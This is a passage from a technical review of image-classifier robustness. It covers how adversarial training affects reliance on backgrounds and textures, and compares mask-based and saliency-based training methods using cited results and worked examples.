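ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, and adversarial training makes networks worse at recognising rotated pictures. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, tested many of the same networks as Moayeri and colleagues. ℓ2 training with a budget of 3 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.9 to 63.8 per cent on rotated images, and from 97.2 to 92.8 per cent on images with only the colour removed. Some of the loss on ObjectNet could therefore come from rotated objects rather than unfamiliar backgrounds.

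ImageNet-C cannot rule this out, because it contains no rotations or new viewpoints. The constant ratio is also weaker evidence about corruptions than it seems, because Moayeri and colleagues used ImageNet-C's noise, blur and digital corruptions but not its weather corruptions, such as fog. Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on foggy images.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, tested networks on all 15 corruption types, using only images that both the standard and adversarially trained versions of a network classified correctly without corruption. Adversarial training lowered average accuracy on the corrupted images from 56.9 to 48.8 per cent for ResNet-50 and from 58.3 to 38.8 per cent for GoogLeNet, but raised it from 35.1 to 44.9 per cent for AlexNet. Although both versions started at 100 per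 cent, they are not fully comparable, because the weaker one may have classified the original images correctly by smaller margins. Even so, the drops for ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet show that adversarial training can make networks less robust to changes that leave the link between object and background intact.

ImageNet-9 gives the clearest evidence of greater reliance on backgrounds, since its two versions differ only in where the background comes from and the networks can be tested without adding a new layer. The ObjectNet and Waterbirds results are consistent with this finding but add less evidence than two more datasets normally would.

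### Pitting shape against texture

Texture is another shortcut in natural photographs. A network can often recognise an elephant from a patch of skin without using the animal's outline. The skin counts as a core feature rather than a spurious one because it is part of the elephant, but people rely on texture much less than standard networks do. A network that relies on texture can fail on drawings or silhouettes.

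Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures that combine two animals or objects. They did so as follows:

1. Choose a picture of an object on a white background, such as a cat.
2. Choose a picture of a texture, such as elephant skin.
3. Use style transfer, a method that repaints one image in the style of another, to give the cat the texture of elephant skin.
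4. Ask people and networks to choose among 16 categories, including "cat" and "elephant".

They made 1,280 such images from objects and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly on their own. An answer of "cat" counts as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision, while any other answer is left out:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

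People chose the shape in 95.9 per cent of these decisions. The figure was 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, the highest of the four networks. Testing the networks on silhouettes would have been less informative, because silhouettes look nothing like their training images and the networks might fail for that reason alone.

Texture bias depends on training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape bias rose to 81 per cent. According to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), distorting the colours of training images and adding noise or blur also reduces texture bias, while random cropping increases it.

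### Adversarial training increases shape bias

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18s on three datasets. They included a kind of control that the background tests lack, an "underfitting" network with standard training but clean accuracy similar to that of some adversarially trained networks. They tested all the networks on images repainted in the styles of paintings, scoring each network only on images it had classified correctly before the change.

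| Network, trained on Caltech-256 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on repainted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% |
| Underfitting | 69.0% | 9.8% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training, budget 8 | 69.8% | 21.6% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 66.4% | 19.8% |

The underfitting network did worse than the standard one, so lower clean accuracy does not explain the advantage of adversarial training here. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy on repainted images from about 7 per cent to between 15 and 21 per cent.

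Zhang and Zhu also pushed pixel values towards black or white, which removes much of the texture but keeps contours. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at their saturation level of 8 and almost 1 at 1,024. As the level rose, adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy than standard ones. When Zhang and Zhu cut images into square patches and shuffled them, which destroys shape but keeps local texture, the adversarially trained networks generally lost more accuracy.

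ImageNet networks behave in a similar way. Chen and colleagues found that ℓ2 adversarial training with a budget of 3 raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22 to 70 per cent, and that of GoogLeNet and AlexNet from about 25 to 65 per cent. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 4 to 22 per cent on silhouettes but fell from 58 to 34 per cent on images that had been cut up and shuffled.

Gavrikov and colleagues extended the test to ℓ∞ training and to XCiT, a type of transformer. Their cue-conflict score is the share of all images that a network labels by shape, so texture answers and answers that match neither cue both count as failures. A network that gave 200 shape answers, 500 texture answers and 500 others would have a cue-conflict score of 17 per cent but a shape bias of 29 per cent, because shape bias excludes the other answers.

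| Network | ImageNet | Cue conflict | Silhouettes | Changed contrast | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.8% | 17.4% | 48.1% | 83.6% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget 3 | 62.8% | 44.0% | 60.6% | 32.1% | 26.1% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 63.9% | 43.1% | 58.8% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| XCiT-S12, standard | 82.0% | 25.6% | 61.9% | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| XCiT-S12, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 72.3% | 46.8% | 63.8% | 47.6% | 40.5% |
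| People | – | 77.6% | 75.3% | 66.1% | 55.4% |

ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training increased the cue-conflict score by about the same amount. Only ℓ2 training consistently increased the background gap, so a shift towards shape does not by itself predict how a network will treat backgrounds.

A preference for shape does not guarantee broader robustness either. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on repainted photographs, and it became both more shape-biased and more robust to noise and changes in contrast. Adversarial training gave ResNet-50 a similar preference for shape but reduced its accuracy on noisy images, and reduced it much more on images with changed contrast.

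### How both effects can occur in one network

Texture and background differ in how easily an attacker can change them, so these findings need not be contradictory even if both are shortcuts. Fine texture consists of small, low-contrast variations between neighbouring pixels, while the difference between sea and land also involves broad areas of colour and brightness.

The size of each pattern shows why this matters. Imagine a faint hull texture that varies by two grey levels across 30,000 pixel values. Its ℓ2 length, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

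(2/255) × √30,000 = 1.4

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3 could completely reverse the texture, which takes a change of 2.7. If sea and land differ by 50 grey levels across 100,000 values, that difference has an ℓ2 length of 62, so the same attacker can hardly affect it. Adversarial training therefore discourages the network from relying on the texture, but not from relying on the sea.

The hull's outline can survive adversarial training for the same reason the sea can. The next table uses invented amounts of evidence to show what happens if the training removes the texture and changes nothing else.

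| Evidence for "ship" | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fine texture on the hull | 5 | 0 |
| Outline of the hull | 2 | 2 |
| Open water | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shape as a share of evidence from the object | 29% | 100% |
| Background as a share of all evidence | 18% | 43% |

The network now relies entirely on shape when it uses the object, but the background also contributes a larger share of its decision. A cue-conflict test would detect the shift towards shape but not the greater reliance on water in the background, because the test's objects come from pictures with white backgrounds.

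If the network recognised the background mainly by its fine texture, such as the grain of grass, adversarial training would weaken the background cue too. This could explain some of the cases in which the gap shrank. The norm may also matter, because in the linear theory ℓ2 attacks favour predictors that spread their weights over many pixels, and the background often covers more pixels than the object.

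Several results support this account. Zhang and Zhu removed the fine detail from Caltech-256 images and kept only the broad patterns. A network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations classified 71.1 per cent of these images correctly, compared with 15.8 per cent for the standard network. When they kept only the fine detail, the adversarially trained network classified 3.6 per cent correctly and the standard network 16.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training made filters in AlexNet's first layer smoother, so they blocked pixel noise. Many internal units also switched from detecting objects to detecting simpler patterns such as colours and textures. Large areas of uniform colour are common in backgrounds, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether these units respond to them.

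Gavrikov and colleagues give a similar explanation for shape bias: adversarial training moves decisions from fine detail to broad structure. They add that this does not explain all their results. In their tests, adversarial training made repainted images easier for ResNets but harder for XCiT, and removing fine detail gave adversarially trained ResNet-50s little or no advantage. None of these studies measured background and texture reliance together while varying how coarse each pattern was, which would test the explanation more directly.

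### Larger networks, transformers and CLIP

The 2022 background tests used convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks have since become more accurate. XCiT-L12, the largest transformer that Gavrikov and colleagues tested, scores 73.8 per cent on ImageNet after ℓ∞ training, close to the 75.8 per cent of a standard ResNet-50. Its cue-conflict score is 48.8 per cent, so adversarial training also increases shape bias in larger transformers.

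Testing such a network on ImageNet-9 would help separate the two explanations for the larger gaps. The gaps should shrink as clean accuracy improves if they come mainly from poor object recognition, but remain if adversarial training leads networks to rely on broad, stable patterns of any kind. Gavrikov and colleagues did not test networks on images with changed backgrounds.

In a much larger study of natural shifts, *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 robust models, including vision transformers, on shifted images. For ImageNet, the shifts included ObjectNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. On average, robust accuracy on ImageNet was 27 points lower under these shifts than on the usual test images. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model, shifts reduced accuracy from 70.7 to 44.4 per cent under attack, and from 93.2 to 76.0 per cent without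 one.

Models that were more robust on the usual images were generally more robust on shifted ones too, but the gains were smaller. On ImageNet, a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on the usual images corresponded to a gain of only about one point on foggy ones. Li and colleagues estimate by extending the trend that a model with perfect robust accuracy on ImageNet would still reach only 43 per cent on average under the shifts. Of the designs they compared, vision transformers did best relative to the trend.

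These results show that adversarial robustness itself weakens when the pictures change, but not whether adversarial training makes a model rely more on backgrounds. Testing that would require comparing each model with a standard model of the same design on a test that changes only the background, and OODRobustBench includes neither ImageNet-9 nor Waterbirds.

The benchmark does show that a model can have one kind of robustness and almost none of the other. Two leading methods for handling corruptions kept 80.3 and 83.5 per cent clean accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images, more than the most robust model, but scored 0.1 and 1.0 per cent on the usual images under attack.

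In *R-TPT* (2025), a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 also coped well with natural shifts but had only 0.1 per cent accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures. R-TPT adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each image as it classifies it, which raised that accuracy to 47.7 per cent with little effect on clean accuracy. This defence needs no adversarial training, so its results don't show whether adversarially training CLIP would increase its reliance on backgrounds. It remains unknown whether the 2022 pattern holds for large transformers and CLIP, but every adversarially trained transformer that Gavrikov and colleagues tested shifted from texture to shape.

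## Training a model to ignore irrelevant image regions

Ordinary adversarial training does little to stop a network from using the sea to recognise ships, because the perturbations are too small to turn sea into land. If a mask marks the ship's pixels, a developer can allow much larger perturbations to all the other pixels. The training loss then rises whenever the network depends on the sea.

### Moving the attack off the object

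With m as the mask of irrelevant pixels, Heo and colleagues train a network to minimise the following, averaged over the training images:

L(θ, x, y) + α · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ κ of L(θ, x + m ⊙ δ, y)

The first term is the standard loss, and α sets the weight of the second. The budget κ can be much larger than the usual ε because the mask multiplies the perturbation by zero on the object. Changing every pixel of a ship by 100 grey levels could hide it, but the ship stays visible if only the water changes that much. Heo and colleagues tried budgets from 0.03 to 5 for their worst-case attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 is about eight grey levels, and a budget of 1 already covers the whole range.

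A linear predictor with one hull feature and one water feature illustrates what the mask changes. The table gives the furthest each attacker can move its prediction.

| Weights (hull, water) | Ordinary attack, ε = 0.03 | Masked attack, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 0, 1 | 0.03 | 1 |

The ordinary attack damages all three predictors equally, so training against it does not favor reliance on the hull. The masked attack harms a predictor in proportion to its weight on the water. But it never alters the hull, so training against it does not directly discourage the network from using fragile patterns there.

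### Random noise outside the core

Singla and colleagues used a version of this idea with random noise in place of an attacker. In their Core Risk Minimization, a core mask c equals 1 on the object, and the network minimises the average loss on

x + (1 − c) ⊙ z

where z is normally distributed noise. If an image has no mask, setting c to 1 everywhere brings back standard training. Singla and colleagues wanted this option because spurious features are sometimes useful. A bright flame can hide a matchstick completely, for example, but it is still good evidence that there is one.

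Averaging over all possible noise is impractical, so the researchers drew one sample per image at each step. The networks overfitted to the noise and became less accurate on unaltered images, so the researchers left the noise out of randomly chosen batches. They also tried a gradient penalty, which adds the squared length of the loss gradient over the non-core pixels to the loss. This penalizes sensitivity to small changes in those pixels.

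They trained ResNet-50s on about 1.05 million images from Salient ImageNet-1M. The results are averages of four runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise outside the core | Noise on the core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| Random noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

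Using both methods raised core accuracy, which is accuracy with noise outside the core, by almost 12 points without lowering clean accuracy. Noise alone raised core accuracy by about 7 points, but the resulting core accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs.

The test adds the same kind of noise as the training, which favours the networks trained on noise. These networks may have learned to cope with noisy backgrounds while still using the sea visible under the noise. A general tolerance of noise cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy did not rise when noise was added to the core.

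### From random noise to guaranteed bounds

Singla and colleagues mention that adversarial changes could replace the random noise. Heo and colleagues tried this and compared four methods:

- Avg-Ex averages the loss over several samples of random noise in the masked region.
- PGD-Ex uses seven steps of PGD to search for the most harmful change in that region.
- IBP-Ex calculates a limit on the harm that any permitted change could do.
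- Grad-Reg, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a gradient penalty on the masked pixels and uses no perturbations.

IBP stands for interval bound propagation. Suppose a unit computes 2h − w, where h is a hull pixel with value 0.6 and w is a masked pixel that can take any value from 0 to 1. The unit's output must lie between 0.2 and 1.2. Passing such ranges through every layer gives a lowest and highest possible score for each class. IBP-Ex trains on the lowest score for the true class and the highest scores for the others. If the true class still scores highest, no permitted change to the masked region can change the prediction.

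These limits can be too loose. Suppose the score for "ship" is 1 + w and the score for "truck" is 0.5 + w, where w is between 0 and 1. The score for "ship" is always 0.5 higher, but its lowest value is 1 and the highest value for "truck" is 1.5, so the method cannot certify the answer. This looseness can accumulate from layer to layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers. For a small network, it takes little compute. On their skin-lesion images, IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long as standard training, and PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long.

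A classifier trained with any of these methods can label new photographs without masks. But a guarantee for a particular photograph still requires a mask, because the calculation depends on which pixels may change.

### Leaves, skin lesions and decoy digits

Heo and colleagues tested the methods on datasets with a known spurious feature. In the first, the network must distinguish healthy leaves from leaves with a disease that causes black spots. Standard networks had used the nutrient solution behind the leaves to classify them, so the test images have a single average colour as their background. The second dataset contains images of cancerous and harmless skin lesions. A coloured patch appears beside about half of the harmless lesions but none of the cancerous ones.

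In the third dataset, Decoy-MNIST, each training image shows a handwritten digit next to a simple coloured pattern that reveals the digit's label. The digit and the pattern swap sides at random. In the test images, the pattern corresponds to a different digit.

| Training | Leaves, worst group | Skin lesions, worst group | Decoy-MNIST, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.8% | 55.9% | 15.1% |
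| Group-based | 58.0% | 58.5% | 64.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 68.2% | 60.2% | 72.5% |
| Random noise (Avg-Ex) | 64.5% | 55.2% | 29.5% |
| PGD-Ex | 78.5% | 64.4% | 67.6% |
| IBP-Ex | 73.8% | 64.2% | 68.1% |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 76.7% | 67.5% | 96.9% |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 80.1% | 65.2% | 96.9% |

PGD-Ex did better than random noise on all three datasets. On the skin lesion dataset, random noise was no better than standard training. Combining a perturbation method with the gradient penalty made the largest difference on Decoy-MNIST, where the combination reached 96.9 per cent and neither method came close alone.

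Heo and colleagues call the comparison unfair to Sagawa and colleagues' group-based method because a mask for every image carries more information than a group label. For leaves and digits, the groups used for evaluation are the classes. If the group-based method used the same groups, it received no information about the background.

Masks can also be used when few or no images break the usual correlation. Group-based training needs enough of these images, such as photos of ships on land, however good its group labels are. A developer can mask the water even if every ship in the collection is at sea. Heo and colleagues point to medical imaging as a field where images of the missing groups may be hard to collect.

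The leaf test closely matches the training, because it replaces the same background region that the masks mark as irrelevant. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that any method that diverts a network from the background can do well on this test. They also added noise to the backgrounds. At the strongest noise level, worst-group accuracy was 22.0 per cent for standard training, 34.8 per cent for the gradient penalty and 50.8 per cent for PGD-Ex with the penalty.

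They also fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-18 on six classes from Salient ImageNet. PGD-Ex raised RCS from 0.48 to 0.59 and lowered clean accuracy from 96.4 to 93.8 per cent. Adding the gradient penalty to PGD-Ex gave an RCS of 0.65 and a clean accuracy of 94.6 per cent. The penalty alone raised RCS only to 0.53 and lowered accuracy further, to 88.3 per cent. The test used only about 150 images, so one percentage point of accuracy corresponds to one or two images.

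### Fewer false alarms but more missed cancers

The accuracy for each group of skin lesions gives a less favourable picture than the worst-group figures.

| Training | Harmless, no patch | Harmless, with patch | Cancerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

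A network that treats the patch as a sign of a harmless lesion can also treat its absence as a sign of cancer. This helps the network detect cancers but also causes false alarms for harmless lesions without patches. PGD-Ex raised accuracy on those lesions by 9.5 points and lowered accuracy on cancers by 7.9.

The average accuracy on the two groups without patches was 67.8 per cent with standard training, 68.6 per cent with PGD-Ex and 70.0 per cent with PGD-Ex and the penalty. Most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy therefore comes from trading one kind of error for another rather than from recognising lesions better. This trade could do harm in cancer screening, where a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm, unless the developer also adjusts the threshold for reporting a cancer.

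Models trained with PGD-Ex also kept much of their reliance on the patch. Heo and colleagues painted over the patches in an average colour to resemble skin. For PGD-Ex, accuracy on the harmless lesions with painted-over patches fell from 99.0 to 62.2 per cent, close to its accuracy on harmless lesions that never had a patch. For IBP-Ex, it fell from 98.5 to 81.6 per cent. Heo and colleagues suggest that PGD sometimes misses the most harmful change, whereas IBP covers every permitted change. The standard deviation across runs was about 17 points for both methods, so the difference between them is uncertain.

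### Why gradient penalties need a smooth network

A gradient describes only very small changes around one image. Suppose that w measures how much a background looks like water, with w = 1 for every ship in the training set and w = 0 for every car. Consider a network whose score for "ship" is

f(w) = 3w² − 2w³

The score is 1 for the ships and 0 for the cars, so the network depends entirely on the background. But its gradient, 6w − 6w², is zero at both w = 0 and w = 1, so a gradient penalty on the training images would also be zero. A masked attack with a budget of 1 can move a ship from w = 1 to w = 0, which changes the score from 1 to 0. The attack needs a large budget to expose the problem, because a budget of 0.1 would lower the score only to 0.97.

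The gradient penalty works better if the network cannot bend so sharply between training images. Heo and colleagues analysed this with Gaussian processes, statistical models in which a length scale sets how quickly the prediction can vary. They prove that, with a gradient penalty, the change in the prediction has a lower bound that shrinks only as the function becomes smoother. For training against perturbations, they prove an upper bound:

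|change in prediction| ≤ 2C · r · δ_max · f_max

Here r is the expected value of the inverse squared length scale, so a smoother function has a smaller r. δ_max is the largest change in the irrelevant feature, and f_max is the largest prediction. C is the greatest distance, measured along the irrelevant feature, from any possible input to the nearest one on which training achieved a low loss. A more thorough attack during training makes C smaller, which lowers the bound without requiring a smoother function.

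The proofs concern regression with two features, but a small network behaved the same way. With a gradient penalty alone, its decision boundary did not depend on the irrelevant feature near each training point, but it curved between the points. The boundary became straight only when Heo and colleagues also penalised large weights. IBP-Ex gave a nearly straight boundary without the weight penalty.

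Penalising large weights also makes the network less sensitive to the object, because developers usually cannot smooth a network only in the irrelevant directions. The gradient penalty alone can have the same effect. Halving all of a network's outputs cuts the squared gradient to a quarter but leaves the background's share of the contribution unchanged. On Decoy-MNIST, the best network with a gradient penalty had a very small gradient on the decoy, but still about a quarter the size of its gradient on the digit. With IBP-Ex, the gradient on the decoy was far larger in absolute terms but only a twentieth the size of the gradient on the digit.

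*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) keeps the penalty on explanations, such as gradients, but makes the explanations robust to small changes in the image. It argues that earlier methods optimise an unreliable signal because tiny perturbations can change an explanation. In the example above, the gradient is zero at w = 1 but 0.54 at w = 0.9, so a penalty that also covered nearby values would detect the dependence on water.

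### When most of the image is irrelevant

Perturbation methods have the opposite weakness. They can handle large changes, but they become less effective when many irrelevant pixels carry the same information. Heo and colleagues show this for random noise in a linear regression. Each of D irrelevant features equals the target y exactly, while the single relevant feature equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds noise of variance 1 to every irrelevant feature. The resulting weights are:

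- each irrelevant feature: 1/(D + K)
- the relevant feature: K/(D + K)

With D = 100 and K = 1, every feature gets a weight of 1/101, including the relevant one, so the irrelevant features together supply 99 per cent of the total weight. This happens because averaging reduces independent noise. During training, each irrelevant feature is as noisy as the relevant one, but the average of 100 of them has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If all the irrelevant features equal −1 after training while the relevant feature correctly equals +1, the prediction is −0.98.

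Stronger training noise increases the relevant feature's share of the weight, but only gradually. In this example, the noise would need a standard deviation of 30 instead of 1 for that feature to get 90 per cent of the weight.

The proof does not cover worst-case attacks. In a linear model, random noise partly cancels out across the irrelevant features, but an attacker can push them all in the same direction. If 100 irrelevant features share a total weight of 1 equally, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature typically moves the prediction by about 0.1, while an attacker who can change each feature by up to 1 can move it by 1. In a nonlinear network, the attacker must first find the right direction for each pixel, which Heo and colleagues expect to get harder as the number of pixels grows.

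The Decoy-MNIST results fit this account. Half of each image is irrelevant, and every pixel in that half reveals the label. Random noise reached only 29.5 per cent accuracy and PGD-Ex 67.6 per cent. PGD-Ex's accuracy also depended heavily on the budget, rising from 19.1 per cent at a budget of 0.1 to 62.5 per cent at 1 and 74.6 per cent at 2, then falling to 57.0 per cent at 5.

Adding the gradient penalty helps because it acts on every masked pixel at once without any search, while the attack tests changes too large for a gradient to describe. Both must be strong enough. Accuracy was 96.9 per cent with an attack budget of 3. It fell to 58.5 per cent when the budget was reduced to 0.1 with the same penalty, and to 75.5 per cent when the budget stayed at 3 but the penalty was made 10,000 times weaker.

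PGD-Ex also worked on a small vision transformer, raising its accuracy on Decoy-MNIST from 10.0 to 64.6 per cent. Penalizing the transformer's attention to the decoy raised accuracy to only 19.0 per cent on its own and gave no further improvement when combined with PGD-Ex. The benefit of combining methods therefore depends on the choice of penalty.

### Using masks to resist attacks anywhere

Two other methods use maps of important pixels to improve ordinary adversarial robustness. They train with small perturbation budgets, and the attacker can change the whole image in their tests.

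Redgrave and Czajka wanted to reduce the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they assume that adversarial training removes fragile features that help predict the label, such as fine feather patterns. Their salient-information-preserving adversarial training therefore perturbs only non-salient pixels, by up to 8/255. The method is close to the second term of Heo and colleagues' objective with a very small κ, but its purpose is to keep fragile features on the object rather than to remove large cues from the background.

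The salient pixels can come from outlines drawn by people or from another network. Redgrave and Czajka used an adversarially trained network and chose the smallest set of pixel values that accounts for half of its total gradient.

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents pixel-reweighted adversarial training (PART), which keeps the full perturbation budget of 8/255 on important pixels and reduces it to 7/255 elsewhere. PART finds the important pixels with heatmaps from the network being trained, after 20 passes of ordinary adversarial training.

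Redgrave and Czajka compared the two methods using AutoAttack:

| Images and network | Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial (PGD) | 74.4% | 62.1% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PART | 80.0% | 70.3% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Salient pixels spared | 82.3% | 72.4% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | Adversarial (PGD) | 83.9% | 76.0% | 45.5% |
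| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | PART | 78.5% | 68.7% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | Salient pixels spared | 86.1% | 75.7% | 36.5% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Adversarial (PGD) | 34.6% | 22.2% | 4.6% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | PART | 46.7% | 30.1% | 4.2% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Salient pixels spared, network's maps | 57.2% | 31.7% | 1.6% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Salient pixels spared, human outlines | 52.3% | 33.7% | 5.0% |

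Sparing salient pixels raised clean accuracy over ordinary adversarial training in every case. The effect on robust accuracy was less consistent. With the larger network on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training had 9 points higher robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On the bird photographs, friendly adversarial training, which needs no maps, was slightly more accurate than sparing the human-drawn outlines, both on unaltered images and at every perturbation budget.

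The gains for ResNet-18 may also be partly due to a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training and measured 82.6 per cent clean accuracy and 41.6 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Both figures are higher than those for any of the three ResNet-18s in the table.

The network trained with human outlines classified a third of the bird photographs correctly when AutoAttack could change the bird by up to 2/255, even though its training images included no altered birds. A standard network classified none correctly. One possible reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so filters that become robust to perturbations in the background may also be robust to perturbations on the bird.

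In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, PART made a smaller difference:

| Images | Clean, ordinary | Clean, PART | Attacked at 8/255, ordinary | Attacked at 8/255, PART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 83.4% | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.1% | 93.1% | 45.5% | 45.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 43.5% | 44.9% | 10.5% | 10.8% |

PART lowers the average budget, which could raise clean accuracy even if the choice of pixels did not matter. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in another experiment by keeping the total budget fixed. They gave one quarter of every image a budget of 6/255 and the other three quarters 12/255. Moving the smaller budget from the bottom right to the upper left raised clean accuracy from 76.8 to 78.0 per cent and accuracy under PGD from 46.8 to 47.7 per cent. The differences are small, but they show that the placement of the smaller budget can matter.

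Neither method reliably removes spurious features. If a network recognises ships by the water, PART's heatmaps will mark the water as important. Redgrave and Czajka found that their automatic maps could include objects beside the bird, such as a hummingbird feeder, and leaving those pixels unchanged preserves the spurious cue. Their human outlines cover only the bird, but a perturbation budget of 8/255 is too small to change a large area of sky or water much. The main tests in both papers measured resistance to attacks, not the effect of changing the background.

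### Attacks aimed at an attribute

Some spurious attributes are not confined to a region that a mask could cover. For example, a classifier that detects smiles may use signs of a person's gender, which can appear all over the face. Developers can alter the attribute with an image generator, but the generator may introduce new correlations. In *Utilizing Adversarial Examples for Bias Mitigation and Accuracy Enhancement*, Shukla, Srikanth and colleagues (2024) used a generator to make faces look more feminine, and it also exaggerated their smiles and darkened their lipstick.

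They used adversarial perturbations instead, in a method that Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, develops further:

1. Train a smile classifier.
2. Add a second final layer that predicts gender from the same internal features.
3. Perturb each training image so that the gender prediction becomes wrong, using FGSM or PGD with budgets of 0.001 and 0.01.
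4. Keep the original smile label, and rank the images by how much they mislead the smile classifier.
5. Fine-tune the smile classifier on the original and perturbed images in order of difficulty.

If the smile classifier uses the features that the attack changes, its predictions will change too, and fine-tuning penalises that change. The method needs a gender label for each image used to train the second layer, but no masks.

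Shukla measured fairness with the equalized-odds gap. If a classifier detects 90 per cent of women's smiles and 85 per cent of men's, and wrongly detects smiles in 10 per cent of unsmiling women and 7 per cent of unsmiling men, the gap is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The table gives results for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with FGSM perturbations.

| Target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
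|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 84.3% | 91.9% | 0.088 | 0.050 |
| Big nose | 80.8% | 82.1% | 0.332 | 0.354 |
| Wavy hair | 81.2% | 82.0% | 0.347 | 0.340 |

The method clearly reduced the gap for smiles, slightly increased it for big noses and hardly changed it for wavy hair. On a second collection of faces, Shukla and colleagues reduced the gap for smiles from 0.074 to 0.054, while accuracy rose from 71.3 to 89.2 per cent. This large rise suggests the original classifier was undertrained, so the extra training may account for part of the improvement. A smaller gap does not guarantee higher worst-group accuracy, because a classifier can narrow the gap by getting worse on the group it handled best.

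A budget of 0.01 is about 2.6 grey levels, far too small to alter long hair or a beard. The attack can disrupt how the network represents these features, but fine-tuning may only teach it to represent them more robustly. Shukla found that attacks on the gender prediction changed the smile prediction less often after training, which would be expected whether the network had learned to ignore the features or only to represent them more robustly. Larger, realistic alterations target the visible cue more directly. Besides its gains on Waterbirds, *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* reports higher worst-group accuracy on a dataset in which big dogs are mostly outdoors and small dogs mostly indoors.

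### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer must supply | What training protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Core Risk Minimization | Core masks, where available, and a noise level | Random noise outside the object |
| Gradient penalty | Masks of irrelevant pixels | Very small changes to those pixels; larger ones only if the network is smooth |
| PGD-Ex | Masks and a budget κ | The most harmful changes up to κ that PGD finds in the masked region |
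| IBP-Ex | Masks, a budget κ and a small network | Every change up to κ in the masked region, where the bound holds |
| Group-based training | Group labels and enough images in each group | High loss on the worst of the named groups |
| Sparing salient pixels | Human or automatic maps and a budget ε | Small changes anywhere, with less loss of clean accuracy |
| PART | Two budgets; the network makes its own maps | Small changes anywhere, with slightly less loss of clean accuracy |
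| Attribute-directed attacks | Attribute labels and small budgets | Small changes that disguise the attribute, and in some cases unequal error rates |

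## Whether removing spurious features makes a classifier harder to attack

If relying on backgrounds helps make a classifier vulnerable, a network that stops using them should withstand more attacks. Mask-based training is a poor test of this prediction. Methods such as PGD-Ex train on perturbed images, which could make a network harder to attack whether or not it uses the background less. Other methods reduce reliance on spurious features without perturbing images, but researchers seem to have rarely tested the resulting models against attacks on the whole image. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and it is mixed.

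### Reducing reliance without perturbations

The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. Misclassifying the 56 adds little to the average loss that standard training minimizes. Sagawa and colleagues' group-based training instead concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) keep the network's internal layers and train only a new final layer, using held-out images with equal numbers from each group. This works if the internal layers already represent the bird's body and the old final layer gave too much weight to the background.

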